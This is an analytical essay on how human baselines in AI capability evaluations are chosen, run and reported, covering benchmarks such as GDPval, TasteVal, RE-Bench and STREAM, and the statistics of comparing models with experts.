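| Specialists in the crops tested | 50, 56, 60, 72, 82 | 64 | 60 | 82 | 88 |

The AI scores 10 points above the five professionals' average but 12 points below their score as a team, so the same results could support a headline that it beat the professionals or one that it lost to them. Its score matches the median specialist's but is below the specialists' average, which two very high scores pull up.

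How much a team gains depends on how it combines its members' answers. If five people each have an independent 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, a majority vote will be right 68% of the time, but that falls to 32% if each has a 40% chance. Discussion can work better than voting, because one person who knows the answer may persuade four who don't.

### Five human baselines

Evaluators have made these choices very differently. AISI tested people on its open-ended biology questions and a similar set in chemistry. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three practical tasks, such as programming a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA.

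Two other tests compare work rather than answers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and models choose experiments in AI research. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare documents, spreadsheets and other products made by AI with those made by people in the same occupation.

| Evaluation | Who provided the human baseline | What the AI has to beat |
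| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's questions | Holders of relevant PhDs, or professionals AISI considered equivalent | 38% in biology, 48% in chemistry |
| SciPredict | Experts recruited separately from those who wrote the questions | About 20% |
| ABC-Bench | Biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology and two years of Python | Averages of 20% to 33%, from 9 to 13 people per task |
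| TasteVal | 24 researchers with experience directly related to their task | The best of at least two attempts at each task |
| GDPval | Professionals with at least 4 years' experience, and 14 on average | One professional's work on each task |

The criteria for who counts as an expert vary. AISI gives four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example of professional experience equivalent to a PhD. Someone with that background may know a lot about regulating dangerous pathogens but may never have done the laboratory work that some of the questions cover. ABC-Bench sensibly checked for both of the skills its tasks combine, but its minimum is low. Someone with a PhD in computational biology and one year of laboratory cloning would qualify.

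### Averages, medians and best attempts

According to Liu and colleagues, every agent they tested beat the median expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks. But the human scores they report are averages, and in a small group the average can be far from the median. Suppose 4 of 12 biologists complete a task perfectly and the other 8 get nothing. Their average is 33%, but their median is zero, so an agent that scores 5% beats the median expert. The choice of statistic matters less for the strongest agents. On the robot task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores, which no expert could have exceeded.

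Average accuracy can also hide how well experts know when they are likely to be right. In SciPredict, human experts predicted about 20% of experimental results correctly, and models predicted between 14% and 26%, depending on the model. The experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right about 80% of the time on the results they rated most predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they rated least predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory deciding which experiments it could safely skip would therefore do much better relying on the experts. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may judge their own predictions better.

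Using the best person as the bar seems strict, but how strict depends on how many people the evaluator tests. The best of *n* scores is below some value *x* only if all *n* scores are. If F(*x*) is the probability that one person scores below *x*, the probability that the best score is below *x* is:

F(x)^n

This probability shrinks as *n* grows, so the best score tends to rise even though nobody has become more skilled. It would rise even if everyone were equally skilled and their scores differed only by luck. The table applies this to plant-disease professionals, assuming that their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 12 points:

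| Professionals tested | Expected best score | Chance that one more professional would beat them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 25% |
| 5 | 64% | 17% |
| 10 | 68% | 9% |
| 100 | 80% | 1% |

The AI that scores 60% would typically beat the best of two professionals, match the best of three and lose to the best of five. The chances in the last column are 1/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 people is equally likely to have the highest score. Unlike the expected scores, these chances don't depend on the bell curve.

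TasteVal compares a model with the best attempt by a human researcher. The person or model being tested proposes experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and the same AI coding agent runs them for everyone. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the human researchers to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. The main result is a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score.

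| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the best human attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |

With the standard setup, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. This is a strong result, because the comparison favours people. The 24 researchers made an average of three attempts per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the highest-scoring one. So the human score combines the best work of up to eight people, and another researcher of the same standard would beat the best of three only about a quarter of the time. The models' scores, by contrast, are averages over six runs per task. Opus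 5.5 would have a larger lead over a typical researcher from the same group. But the best of three is far below the best in the world, so the result doesn't show that the model chooses experiments better than the top AI researchers do.

The lead is also mostly in efficiency. Opus 5.5 reached the human score with less than half the compute, but its final results were only 14% better, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. The rate of progress also depends on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a different standard of human baseline could change the multipliers and even their doubling time.

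### Matching questions to specialists

Suppose a biology test covers ten subfields equally. Every biologist answers 60% of the questions in their own subfield correctly and 20% in each of the other nine, for an overall score of 24%. An AI that answers 40% correctly in every subfield would outscore every biologist on the whole test, even though each of them would do better than the AI in their own subfield.

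A low expert score may therefore mean that most of the questions lay outside each person's field. AISI's question sets cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, computational tools and general knowledge, so even someone with a relevant PhD could find many of the questions unfamiliar. AISI also made the questions difficult on purpose, and we can't tell from the overall scores which explanation is right. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the biologists scored 44%, above their overall 38%, while the chemists scored 38%, below their overall 48%. The best models scored about 83% on these questions, almost 90% higher than the biologists in relative terms.

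The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators, asks about practical laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. Each virologist answered questions tailored to their specialty. They averaged about 22%, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the whole test. The researchers also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person received, and it outscored 94% of them.

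Matching the questions to each person's field gives much better evidence of specialist knowledge than a comparison with biologists in general. It also means the low human score needs an explanation other than people answering outside their field. The questions may depend on experience that even most specialists lack, some of the official answers may be wrong, or people may not have tried hard enough. In SciPredict, many of the results may have been impossible for anyone to predict.

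The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a newer model, Beam, among the highest performers on the Virology Capabilities Test. It also uses a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which SecureBio says a score of 31% is better than the median expert's. On this second test, each expert answered only a subset of questions from their own field, while the model's score covers the whole test. If the experts' subsets were unusually hard or easy, the comparison would be misleading. The virology researchers avoided this problem with o3 by scoring it separately on each expert's subset.

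Tailoring the questions means that fewer people can answer each one, so one person's bad day affects the human score more. Tailored questions also don't always give the right comparison. A government that wants to know whether AI could stand in for a virologist that a terrorist group lacks should compare the AI with virologists on their own subject. But a small laboratory whose only biologist handles every kind of problem may care more about the whole test, where an AI that is fairly good at everything has an advantage.

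### GDPval and the work of one professional

GDPval covers the widest range of professions of the five evaluations. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. They had GPT-4o classify each occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The final list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

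Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. They argue that the most capable models will have their greatest effects in a few fields, so their test covers chip design, cybersecurity, biology and eight others but leaves out government and real estate. This approach makes sense for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, while GDPval's is better for estimating how much ordinary office work AI could do. The choice of fields also determines which professionals a model is compared with, and the same model could be ahead of estate agents but behind chip designers.

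The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks are probably better than average. They needed at least four years' experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management, and they had to pass an interview and a quiz. Each task pairs a request based on the professional's own work with the product the professional made in response. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take about seven hours each on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, and the main results come from those 220.

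To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the products without being told who made them. This takes over an hour on average. Each model completed every task three times, and three people graded each product, which made 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because models' work has recognisable features. Grok, for instance, sometimes included its name.

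Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If one product is always truly better and graders make independent mistakes, each grader would have to choose correctly about 82% of the time to produce that level of agreement, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A model that was better on 80% of tasks would then win only 69% of its comparisons. These mistakes pull results towards 50%, so a large lead by either side looks smaller than it is. Some of the disagreement may reflect taste, because graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy. When other professionals reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, about 23% of their ratings favoured the model.

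When GDPval launched in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In later results, the best model won or tied about 74%. The website AI Prompt Packs reports 83% for GPT-5.4, though it is a weak source for a benchmark result. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI then published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, ran Astra on its own version of GDPval and rated it about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. This gap does not measure how either model compares with a professional.

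Counting ties as successes makes a model look better than counting wins alone. If a model wins 30% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 40%, it "matches or beats" the professionals 60% of the time, but the professionals match or beat the model 70% of the time. At launch, people outright won more than half of their comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1. By the time the best model matched or beat them 74% of the time, they won only about a quarter, a large drop however we count ties.

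GDPval has only one human product per task, so it can't show where a model stands among professionals. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons and never ties might do better work than 60% of professionals on every task, or it might beat every professional on 60% of the tasks and none of them on the rest. GDPval would give the same score in both cases, but in the second an employer could safely hand over many tasks once it knew which they were. Having ten professionals do each of the 220 published tasks would distinguish the two cases, but would take about 15,400 hours of work.

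Each professional also had the hard-to-measure advantage of working on a request from their own job. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by putting all the necessary context in the request. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A company's own staff often work from requests that leave out such details, and they are harder to match than professionals in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that researches AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

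Some evidence suggests that GDPval reflects how useful models are at work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a comparison of 19 kinds of business department, in which the share of requests going to the most advanced models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, but with only 19 departments the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no real relationship.

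### The case for comparing AI with ordinary adults

All of these evaluations compare AI with people chosen for their expertise. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that a much broader group is the right standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The tasks would cover ten abilities, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. A system's score on each ability would be the percentage of people it beats.

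The main advantage of comparing an AI with a broad sample of people is that it can reveal weaknesses that expert tests miss. An AI might answer virology questions better than most virologists but lose track of a conversation that any adult could follow. A test designed to challenge specialists would be unlikely to show this. A broad sample also avoids arguments about who counts as an expert.

A system above the median on all ten abilities would be more impressive than it sounds. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 (0.5^10) would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, but it must still be well below half.

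On a single test, the median person is a much lower bar than the best performers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. This is good evidence about how efficiently the model works out new rules, but even beating the median person on every level would not show how it compares with the best puzzle solvers.

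For the strongest claims, Burnell and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile on every ability. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The 99th percentile doesn't tend to rise as more people take part, but it requires a large sample. A group of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population, and even a group of 300 has a 5% chance.

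A representative sample of adults, however large, is a poor standard for professional skill. If one adult in 2,000 were a virologist, an AI at the 99th percentile for knowledge of virology could still know less than every virologist, because 20 adults in every 2,000 are above that level. Burnell and colleagues accept a similar limit and say that anyone planning to use a system for particular work should also test it on that work. Ordinary adults are the better reference group for a claim about general intelligence, but a claim that AI can do a virologist's job requires a comparison with virologists.

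## How the conditions of a baseline study shift the result

A fair comparison needs more than the right people, because their scores also depend on how the evaluator tests them. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much this matters for questions about images. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the image or only after it. The online participants had these accuracies:

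| Time to look at the image | Question only after the image | Question before the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 AI models tested did better than people in the hardest condition, but only six did better than people in the easiest. Few evaluators would let people see a picture for less than a tenth of a second, so results from ordinary studies probably differ by less. But even with unlimited time, people gained five points from reading the question first.

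The way images are displayed can affect human scores more than the time limit does. The published human score on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, is 99%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored at most 61% on a sample of its questions, even with only two answers to choose from. They probably couldn't make out some of the details, because the images had a fixed size and they couldn't zoom in. An AI that scored 80% would be well below the published human score but well above the scores of these participants.

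### Which side each condition favours

The table lists common problems with baseline studies and their usual effects:

| Problem | What happens | Effect on the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak incentives | People guess or give up | AI looks stronger |
| Short time limit | People run out of time on tasks they could do | AI looks stronger |
| Unfamiliar interface | People lose points because of the software | AI looks stronger |
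| Unequal tools or attempts | One side gets help that the other doesn't | Favours the side with more |
| Secret use of AI | The human score includes some of an AI's ability | AI usually looks weaker |
| Dropout | People who are struggling leave | AI usually looks weaker |
| Few participants | Luck has a large effect on the human score | Either |
| Graders who prefer one style | Presentation earns points | Favours the side with that style |

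Badly designed pay can make guessing the sensible choice. Suppose a question takes 20 minutes to solve and pays $10 whether or not the answer is right. Someone who guesses after one minute earns 20 times as much per hour as someone who solves it. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but it doesn't reward people for getting hard questions right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes sample text about a fictional study that pays experts $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

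Extra attempts can reverse a result. Suppose a person solves a task 30% of the time and an AI solves it 20% of the time. If the AI gets five independent attempts and the evaluator counts any success, its score rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). Whether that is fair depends on the use. It may be realistic for hacking, since a hacker can try five attacks and see which one works, but not for medical diagnosis, since a patient who gets five different diagnoses can't tell which is right.

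Secret use of AI has become harder to rule out as chatbots have improved. Suppose honest participants score 50% on average, but 6 of 20 participants secretly copy answers from a model that scores 80%. The human average rises to 59%, so an AI that scores 55% lands four points below it instead of five points above. The size of the distortion also depends on which chatbot participants use. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that a contaminated baseline could rise whenever a company releases a better model. STREAM's fictional experts are not allowed to use AI but work remotely, so an evaluator would have to trust them or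 record their screens.

Dropout distorts the human score, much as people leaving a profession distort the measured effect of experience. The average rises if struggling participants quit and falls if the best ones leave for better-paid work. A report should therefore give the number of people who started as well as the number who finished. METR's time labels have a similar problem because they leave out failed attempts.

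Graders can favour either the AI or the human professionals. A professional who likes long, well-formatted answers may prefer an AI's work, while one who recognises and dislikes AI writing may mark it down. STREAM cites evidence that language models used as graders recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. Rewriting every answer in the same format would remove some of these cues, although the person rewriting them might also correct mistakes.

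We can't assume that these biases cancel out. Weak incentives, short time limits and awkward software are all cheap and common, and they all lower the human score. This makes a model look more dangerous in a safety test and more impressive in an advertisement. A company that wants to show its model is safe would instead benefit from a human score that is too high.

### Time limits and RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench (2024) shows how much a time limit can matter. AI agents and human experts both attempted its seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. The agents were ahead when both had two hours for a task, but the experts were ahead when both had longer.

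In an invented example, an engineer spends the first hour and a half reading unfamiliar code and then gains 10 points an hour. An agent gains 30 points in the first half hour by trying obvious improvements, and then only 2 points an hour.

| Time allowed | Engineer's score | Agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 5 | 33 |
| 5.5 hours | 40 | 40 |
| 8 hours | 65 | 45 |

The agent would score far ahead of the engineer if the test stopped at two hours, but far behind if it stopped at eight. Both results would be correct for their time limits, but research projects usually take weeks, so the longer limit is better evidence of whether an agent could do a researcher's job. The safest approach is to publish scores at several limits.

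An AI agent and a human engineer given equal hours may still have unequal resources. The agent can use eight hours for four separate two-hour attempts and keep the best, and it may cost much less per hour than the engineer. To find out which one a company should pay for a given job, an evaluator should give them equal budgets in dollars.

Later models have done much better on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists success rates from METR's published records, with each attempt scored as a pass or a fail:

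| Model | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The first two models, from 2024, almost never passed, although agents from that year did better than people at two hours. An agent can make more progress than a person in two hours and still fall short of the pass mark. For the same reason, we can't tell from the 97% how much Opus 4.6 would beat people by, or at which time limits. But people may well have lost their lead on longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

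### Questions chosen because someone failed them

How questions are selected can bias a comparison. Evaluators often want a hard test, so they drop questions that a current model answers correctly. The makers of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, did this with a version of GPT-3. They then wrote more questions without this filter, and *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions.

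The filter removes questions that are easy for the model, but it also removes hard ones that the model happened to get right. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions once. It has a 90% chance of success on each of 400 easy questions, 50% on each of 300 medium ones, and 10% on each of 300 hard ones, which gives an average of 54%. The evaluator keeps only the questions it fails. On average that leaves 40 easy, 150 medium and 270 hard questions, or 460 in total. The next table shows the expected scores:

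| Who takes the test | All 1,000 questions | The 460 kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, on the attempt used for filtering | 54% | 0% |
| The same model on a new attempt | 54% | 30% |
| An equally good model that finds different questions hard | 54% | 54% |
| People who find different questions hard from the model | 60% | 60% |

People are really six points better than the model, but after filtering they appear to be 30 points better, or 60 if the evaluator doesn't run the model again. Filtering also exaggerates progress. If an equally good model comes out a year later, its score of 54% will look like a large improvement on 0%, although AI has not improved.

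Real models share some weaknesses, so a new one would usually score somewhere between the second and third rows. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested this with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a judicial examination. The researchers dropped the questions that one model could answer from the options alone. With the questions hidden, that model scored 20% on the remaining 8,128, which is worse than chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The filter had mostly removed clues that the first model could use, and left many that GPT-5.6 could use.

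*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the ranking of models also depended on which model did the filtering. A model's rank never improved when the filter was built on the same underlying model. According to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), this kind of filter can also remove from a test whole skills that the task needs but the filtering model has already mastered.

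Many recent benchmarks filter questions with several models and drop those that enough of the models answer correctly. This reduces the effect of any one model's luck, but *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) points out that scoring models on questions chosen with their own answers is still circular. Evaluators can avoid this by filtering with one group of models and testing another. They can also publish scores on the unfiltered set.

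Selecting questions by how people answered them biases the human scores instead. GPQA (2023) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with access to the web. The popular "Diamond" subset has 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

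Keeping only the questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts miss would widen the measured gap between the two groups, even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose that every expert has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly and every non-expert has a 34% chance. Two experts and three non-experts attempt each question, and the evaluator keeps it if both experts are right and at least two non-experts are wrong. By chance, 31% of the questions meet this rule. In the answers used to select them, the experts score 100% and the non-experts 20%. New experts and non-experts would average 65% and 34% on the same questions.

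GPQA's makers kept 44% of their questions, which suggests that the questions differ and that part of the gap is real. A new group of experts would therefore probably score between 65% and 100% on Diamond. Comparing an AI with the answers used to select the questions would make it look too weak next to experts and too strong next to non-experts. Comparing it with the experts' 65% on the full set would make it look too strong next to experts, because Diamond leaves out the questions that either expert got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond around the time of GPQA's release, but measuring how far it was behind experts would require new experts to answer the same 198 questions.

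### What evaluators report about their baselines

Readers can correct for some of these problems if they know how the study was run, but papers often leave this out. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Just over half had no human baseline, 28% gave a human score without the number of participants, and about a fifth gave both. One paper mentioned a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. Some of these studies may have been run carefully even though the papers don't report the details.

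In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from many kinds of AI evaluation and recommended ways to improve them. STREAM, which applies to tests of chemical and biological capabilities, adopts several of their points. Evaluators should use a power calculation to work out how many participants they need to detect a difference of a given size. They should also motivate participants to do well, say exactly what they mean by an expert, and disclose whether participants took a shorter or modified version of the test.

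STREAM turns such advice into 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. For a human baseline, a developer earns half a point on testing conditions by stating the time allowed and the resources people could use. To earn the full point, the developer must also state how it motivated people and how long they spent on a typical question. Another criterion gives half a point for reporting the human score and a full point for also reporting a measure of its uncertainty. The model report itself must include all of these details, even if another organisation ran the baseline and published them elsewhere.

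A developer can also omit the baseline and still get full marks if it explains why and offers another way to interpret the score. According to STREAM, most good reasons will probably be that testing people is infeasible, for example because the work is illegal, or uninformative, for example because weaker models already far exceed experts.

The STREAM standard covers only reporting, so a developer that ran a weak study, paying ten bored graduates a flat fee, and described it in full would score better than one that ran an excellent study and described it badly. This is sensible for a first version, because outsiders can criticise a bad study only if they know how it was done. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps. The companies were generally weak at giving example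 questions and describing how they got the best performance from their models.

Government guidance has so far concentrated on testing the AI rather than the people it is compared with. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, announcing it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". But the guide excludes expert capability assessment, which tests whether AI can do specialised tasks at a professional level and is where a good human baseline matters most.

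### How uncertainty in the human score carries over

Evaluators often give a margin of error for the AI and treat the human score as exact. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference between the scores is:

√(human margin² + AI margin²)

In STREAM's sample text, 15 fictional experts score 62% (95% interval 51.7% to 72.3%) and a fictional model scores 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%). If both took the same test, the experts lead by 14.7 points. The margins of error, 10.3 and 5.2 points, combine to 11.5, so the true lead could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 points. Treating the human score as exact would give far too narrow a range, about 10 to 20 points.

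The two intervals overlap slightly, but the range for the difference excludes zero, so checking whether intervals overlap is too strict a test. Suppose a newer model scores 66% with the same margin. It is 4 points ahead of the experts, but the range runs from about 8 points behind to 16 points ahead, so a headline that it "beats experts" would have little support.

Running the model more often would hardly narrow the margin for the difference, which would still be 10.3 points even if the model's score were known exactly. Testing 60 experts instead of 15 would halve the human margin and reduce the margin for the difference to about 7.3 points.

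These calculations also depend on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions they represent. The second is more uncertain, for the same reason that AISI's eight expert tasks gave such a wide range. NIST tested a method for estimating both this wider accuracy and the difficulty of each question on 22 models and three benchmarks. A human baseline adds further uncertainty because another set of people might have done better or worse. Someone who claims that an AI outperforms virologists at virology is generalising to other questions and other virologists, so the margin should cover both.

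### What a baseline costs and where to save

Evaluators can fairly reply that nobody can afford a perfect baseline. The network's guide treats cost as a normal part of designing an evaluation and notes that independent evaluators often have few resources. In STREAM's fictional study, 15 experts working eight hours each at $200 an hour would cost $24,000, plus up to $3,000 in bonuses. Tests of realistic work cost far more. GDPval's 220 published tasks take professionals about seven hours each, so one attempt at every task would cost about $308,000 at the same rate.

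To compare ways of saving money, suppose that professionals succeed on 60% of attempts, and that success rates differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. If a different person makes each attempt, the 95% margin for the human score is:

1.96 × √(0.09/n + 0.15/(n × m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of people who attempt each one. The variance between tasks is 0.09 (0.3²). The total variance is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), which leaves 0.15 for the variance between attempts at the same task.

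| Design | Hours of work | Pay at $200 an hour | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 tasks, three people each | 4,620 | $924,000 | ±4.9 points |
| 220 tasks, one person each | 1,540 | $308,000 | ±6.5 points |
| 73 random tasks, three people each | 1,533 | $306,600 | ±8.6 points |
| 73 random tasks, one person each | 511 | $102,200 | ±11.2 points |

The least harmful way to save money is to have fewer people attempt each task. Going from three people to one cuts the cost by two-thirds and widens the margin of error by only 1.6 points. Spending about the same amount on three attempts at a third of the tasks gives a clearly worse result. But one attempt per task would be a poor choice for an evaluator who wants to know how hard each task is or how the best professionals compare with the average.

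The work should also be spread over many people. Having 44 people do five tasks each would cost the same as having 220 people do one each, but a few unusually good or bad participants would affect the score more, and the formula would give too small a margin of error.

If the budget is still too small, the next best way to save money is to use a random selection of the tasks. This makes the result less precise but doesn't favour the AI or the humans, provided that the evaluator scores the AI on the same selection. Choosing the shortest tasks would cost even less, but the result would be weak evidence about performance on long ones.

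Other ways of saving money would weaken the claim itself. A two-hour limit would cut the cost of one attempt at all 220 tasks to $88,000. The margin of error would be about the same, but many professionals would fail only because they ran out of time, and testing more of them would not fix that. Replacing professionals with students would save money but change the group the AI is compared with. Dropping STREAM's bonuses would save at most 11% of the total and might greatly reduce participants' effort.

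Evaluators can also reuse a baseline, because human scores change slowly compared with AI scores. Used for 20 models, the $308,000 study costs $15,400 per model. Reuse only works if the tasks stay secret and each new model gets the same instructions, tools and scoring as the people did.

An evaluator who can't afford any of this can ask experts what score would be concerning instead of having them take the test. In another of STREAM's examples, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds of discussion that a score above 65% would be highly concerning. If each round took two hours, their time would cost $9,600 at $200 an hour. If a model scored above 65%, the developer could say that it had reached a level specialists consider highly concerning, but not that it had outperformed them.

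## From expert-level tasks to an expert-level system

An insurance company employs a senior claims adjuster who decides how much to pay for storm damage. An evaluator gives an AI system 50 of her old files, and other adjusters, who don't know whose work they are reading, rate its decisions as highly as hers. The system has matched an expert on these tasks, but to treat it as an expert adjuster, the company must assume that the files represent her job, that the system succeeds reliably enough, that it can have the context she has, and that the parts of the job missing from the test aren't the hard ones.

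### From 50 files to the adjuster's job

The files have the advantage of being real work, as GDPval's tasks are, but the adjuster has already chased the missing documents and thrown out the irrelevant ones, which may have been most of the job. Many AI tests are even less like ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of five differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a program scores the answers, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely short, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and little changes unless the AI changes it. A claims adjuster, by contrast, has to deal with builders who inflate their quotes and with damage that gets worse while the roof leaks.

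Human adjusters make mistakes too, so assuming the system is reliable doesn't mean assuming it is perfect. But a system that can flag its likely mistakes can replace far more of an expert's time than an equally accurate one that can't. Suppose the system decides 40 claims a week and gets 95% right. If nobody knows which two decisions are wrong, an adjuster has to check all 40. If the system flags six doubtful claims that include both mistakes, the adjuster has to check only those six.

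Software has a great advantage with context because it can read ten years of the company's claims before it starts work. It has more difficulty with context that nobody wrote down. The adjuster may know that one local builder always quotes high, but she has never put this in an email. Witkin thinks AI should compete with people who have such knowledge, and cites METR researchers' observation that workers mostly attempt tasks they and their employers expect them to complete.

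Many of the missing parts of the job are easy. The company could hire a school leaver to phone customers and photograph roofs. But evaluators also leave out work because they can't score it. The adjuster decides which claims look suspicious enough to investigate, and nobody learns how many of the others were fraudulent. If that decision is the hardest part of her job, the system could match her on all 50 files and still be a poor replacement.

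### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two such hard-to-score tasks. Newsroom America describes the results in its summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In one task, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did much better on coding and optimisation.

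METR's researchers are good judges of whether an evaluation would be useful to METR, but researchers also reject many of each other's ideas. Suppose they find one in ten of their own proposals useful. An equally good AI would have a 12% chance of producing no useful proposals in 20 attempts (0.9^20) and a 0.5% chance of producing none in 50. The strength of METR's result therefore depends on how many designs the models produced and how often the same judges would find human designs useful, ideally without knowing which designs were human.

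The philosophy task probably used a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR (2026) had already used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. To build it, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*) collected short texts that defend a position, along with 951 critiques of those texts. They rated each critique by hand from 0 to 1 on features such as how central the criticised point is and how well the criticism succeeds.

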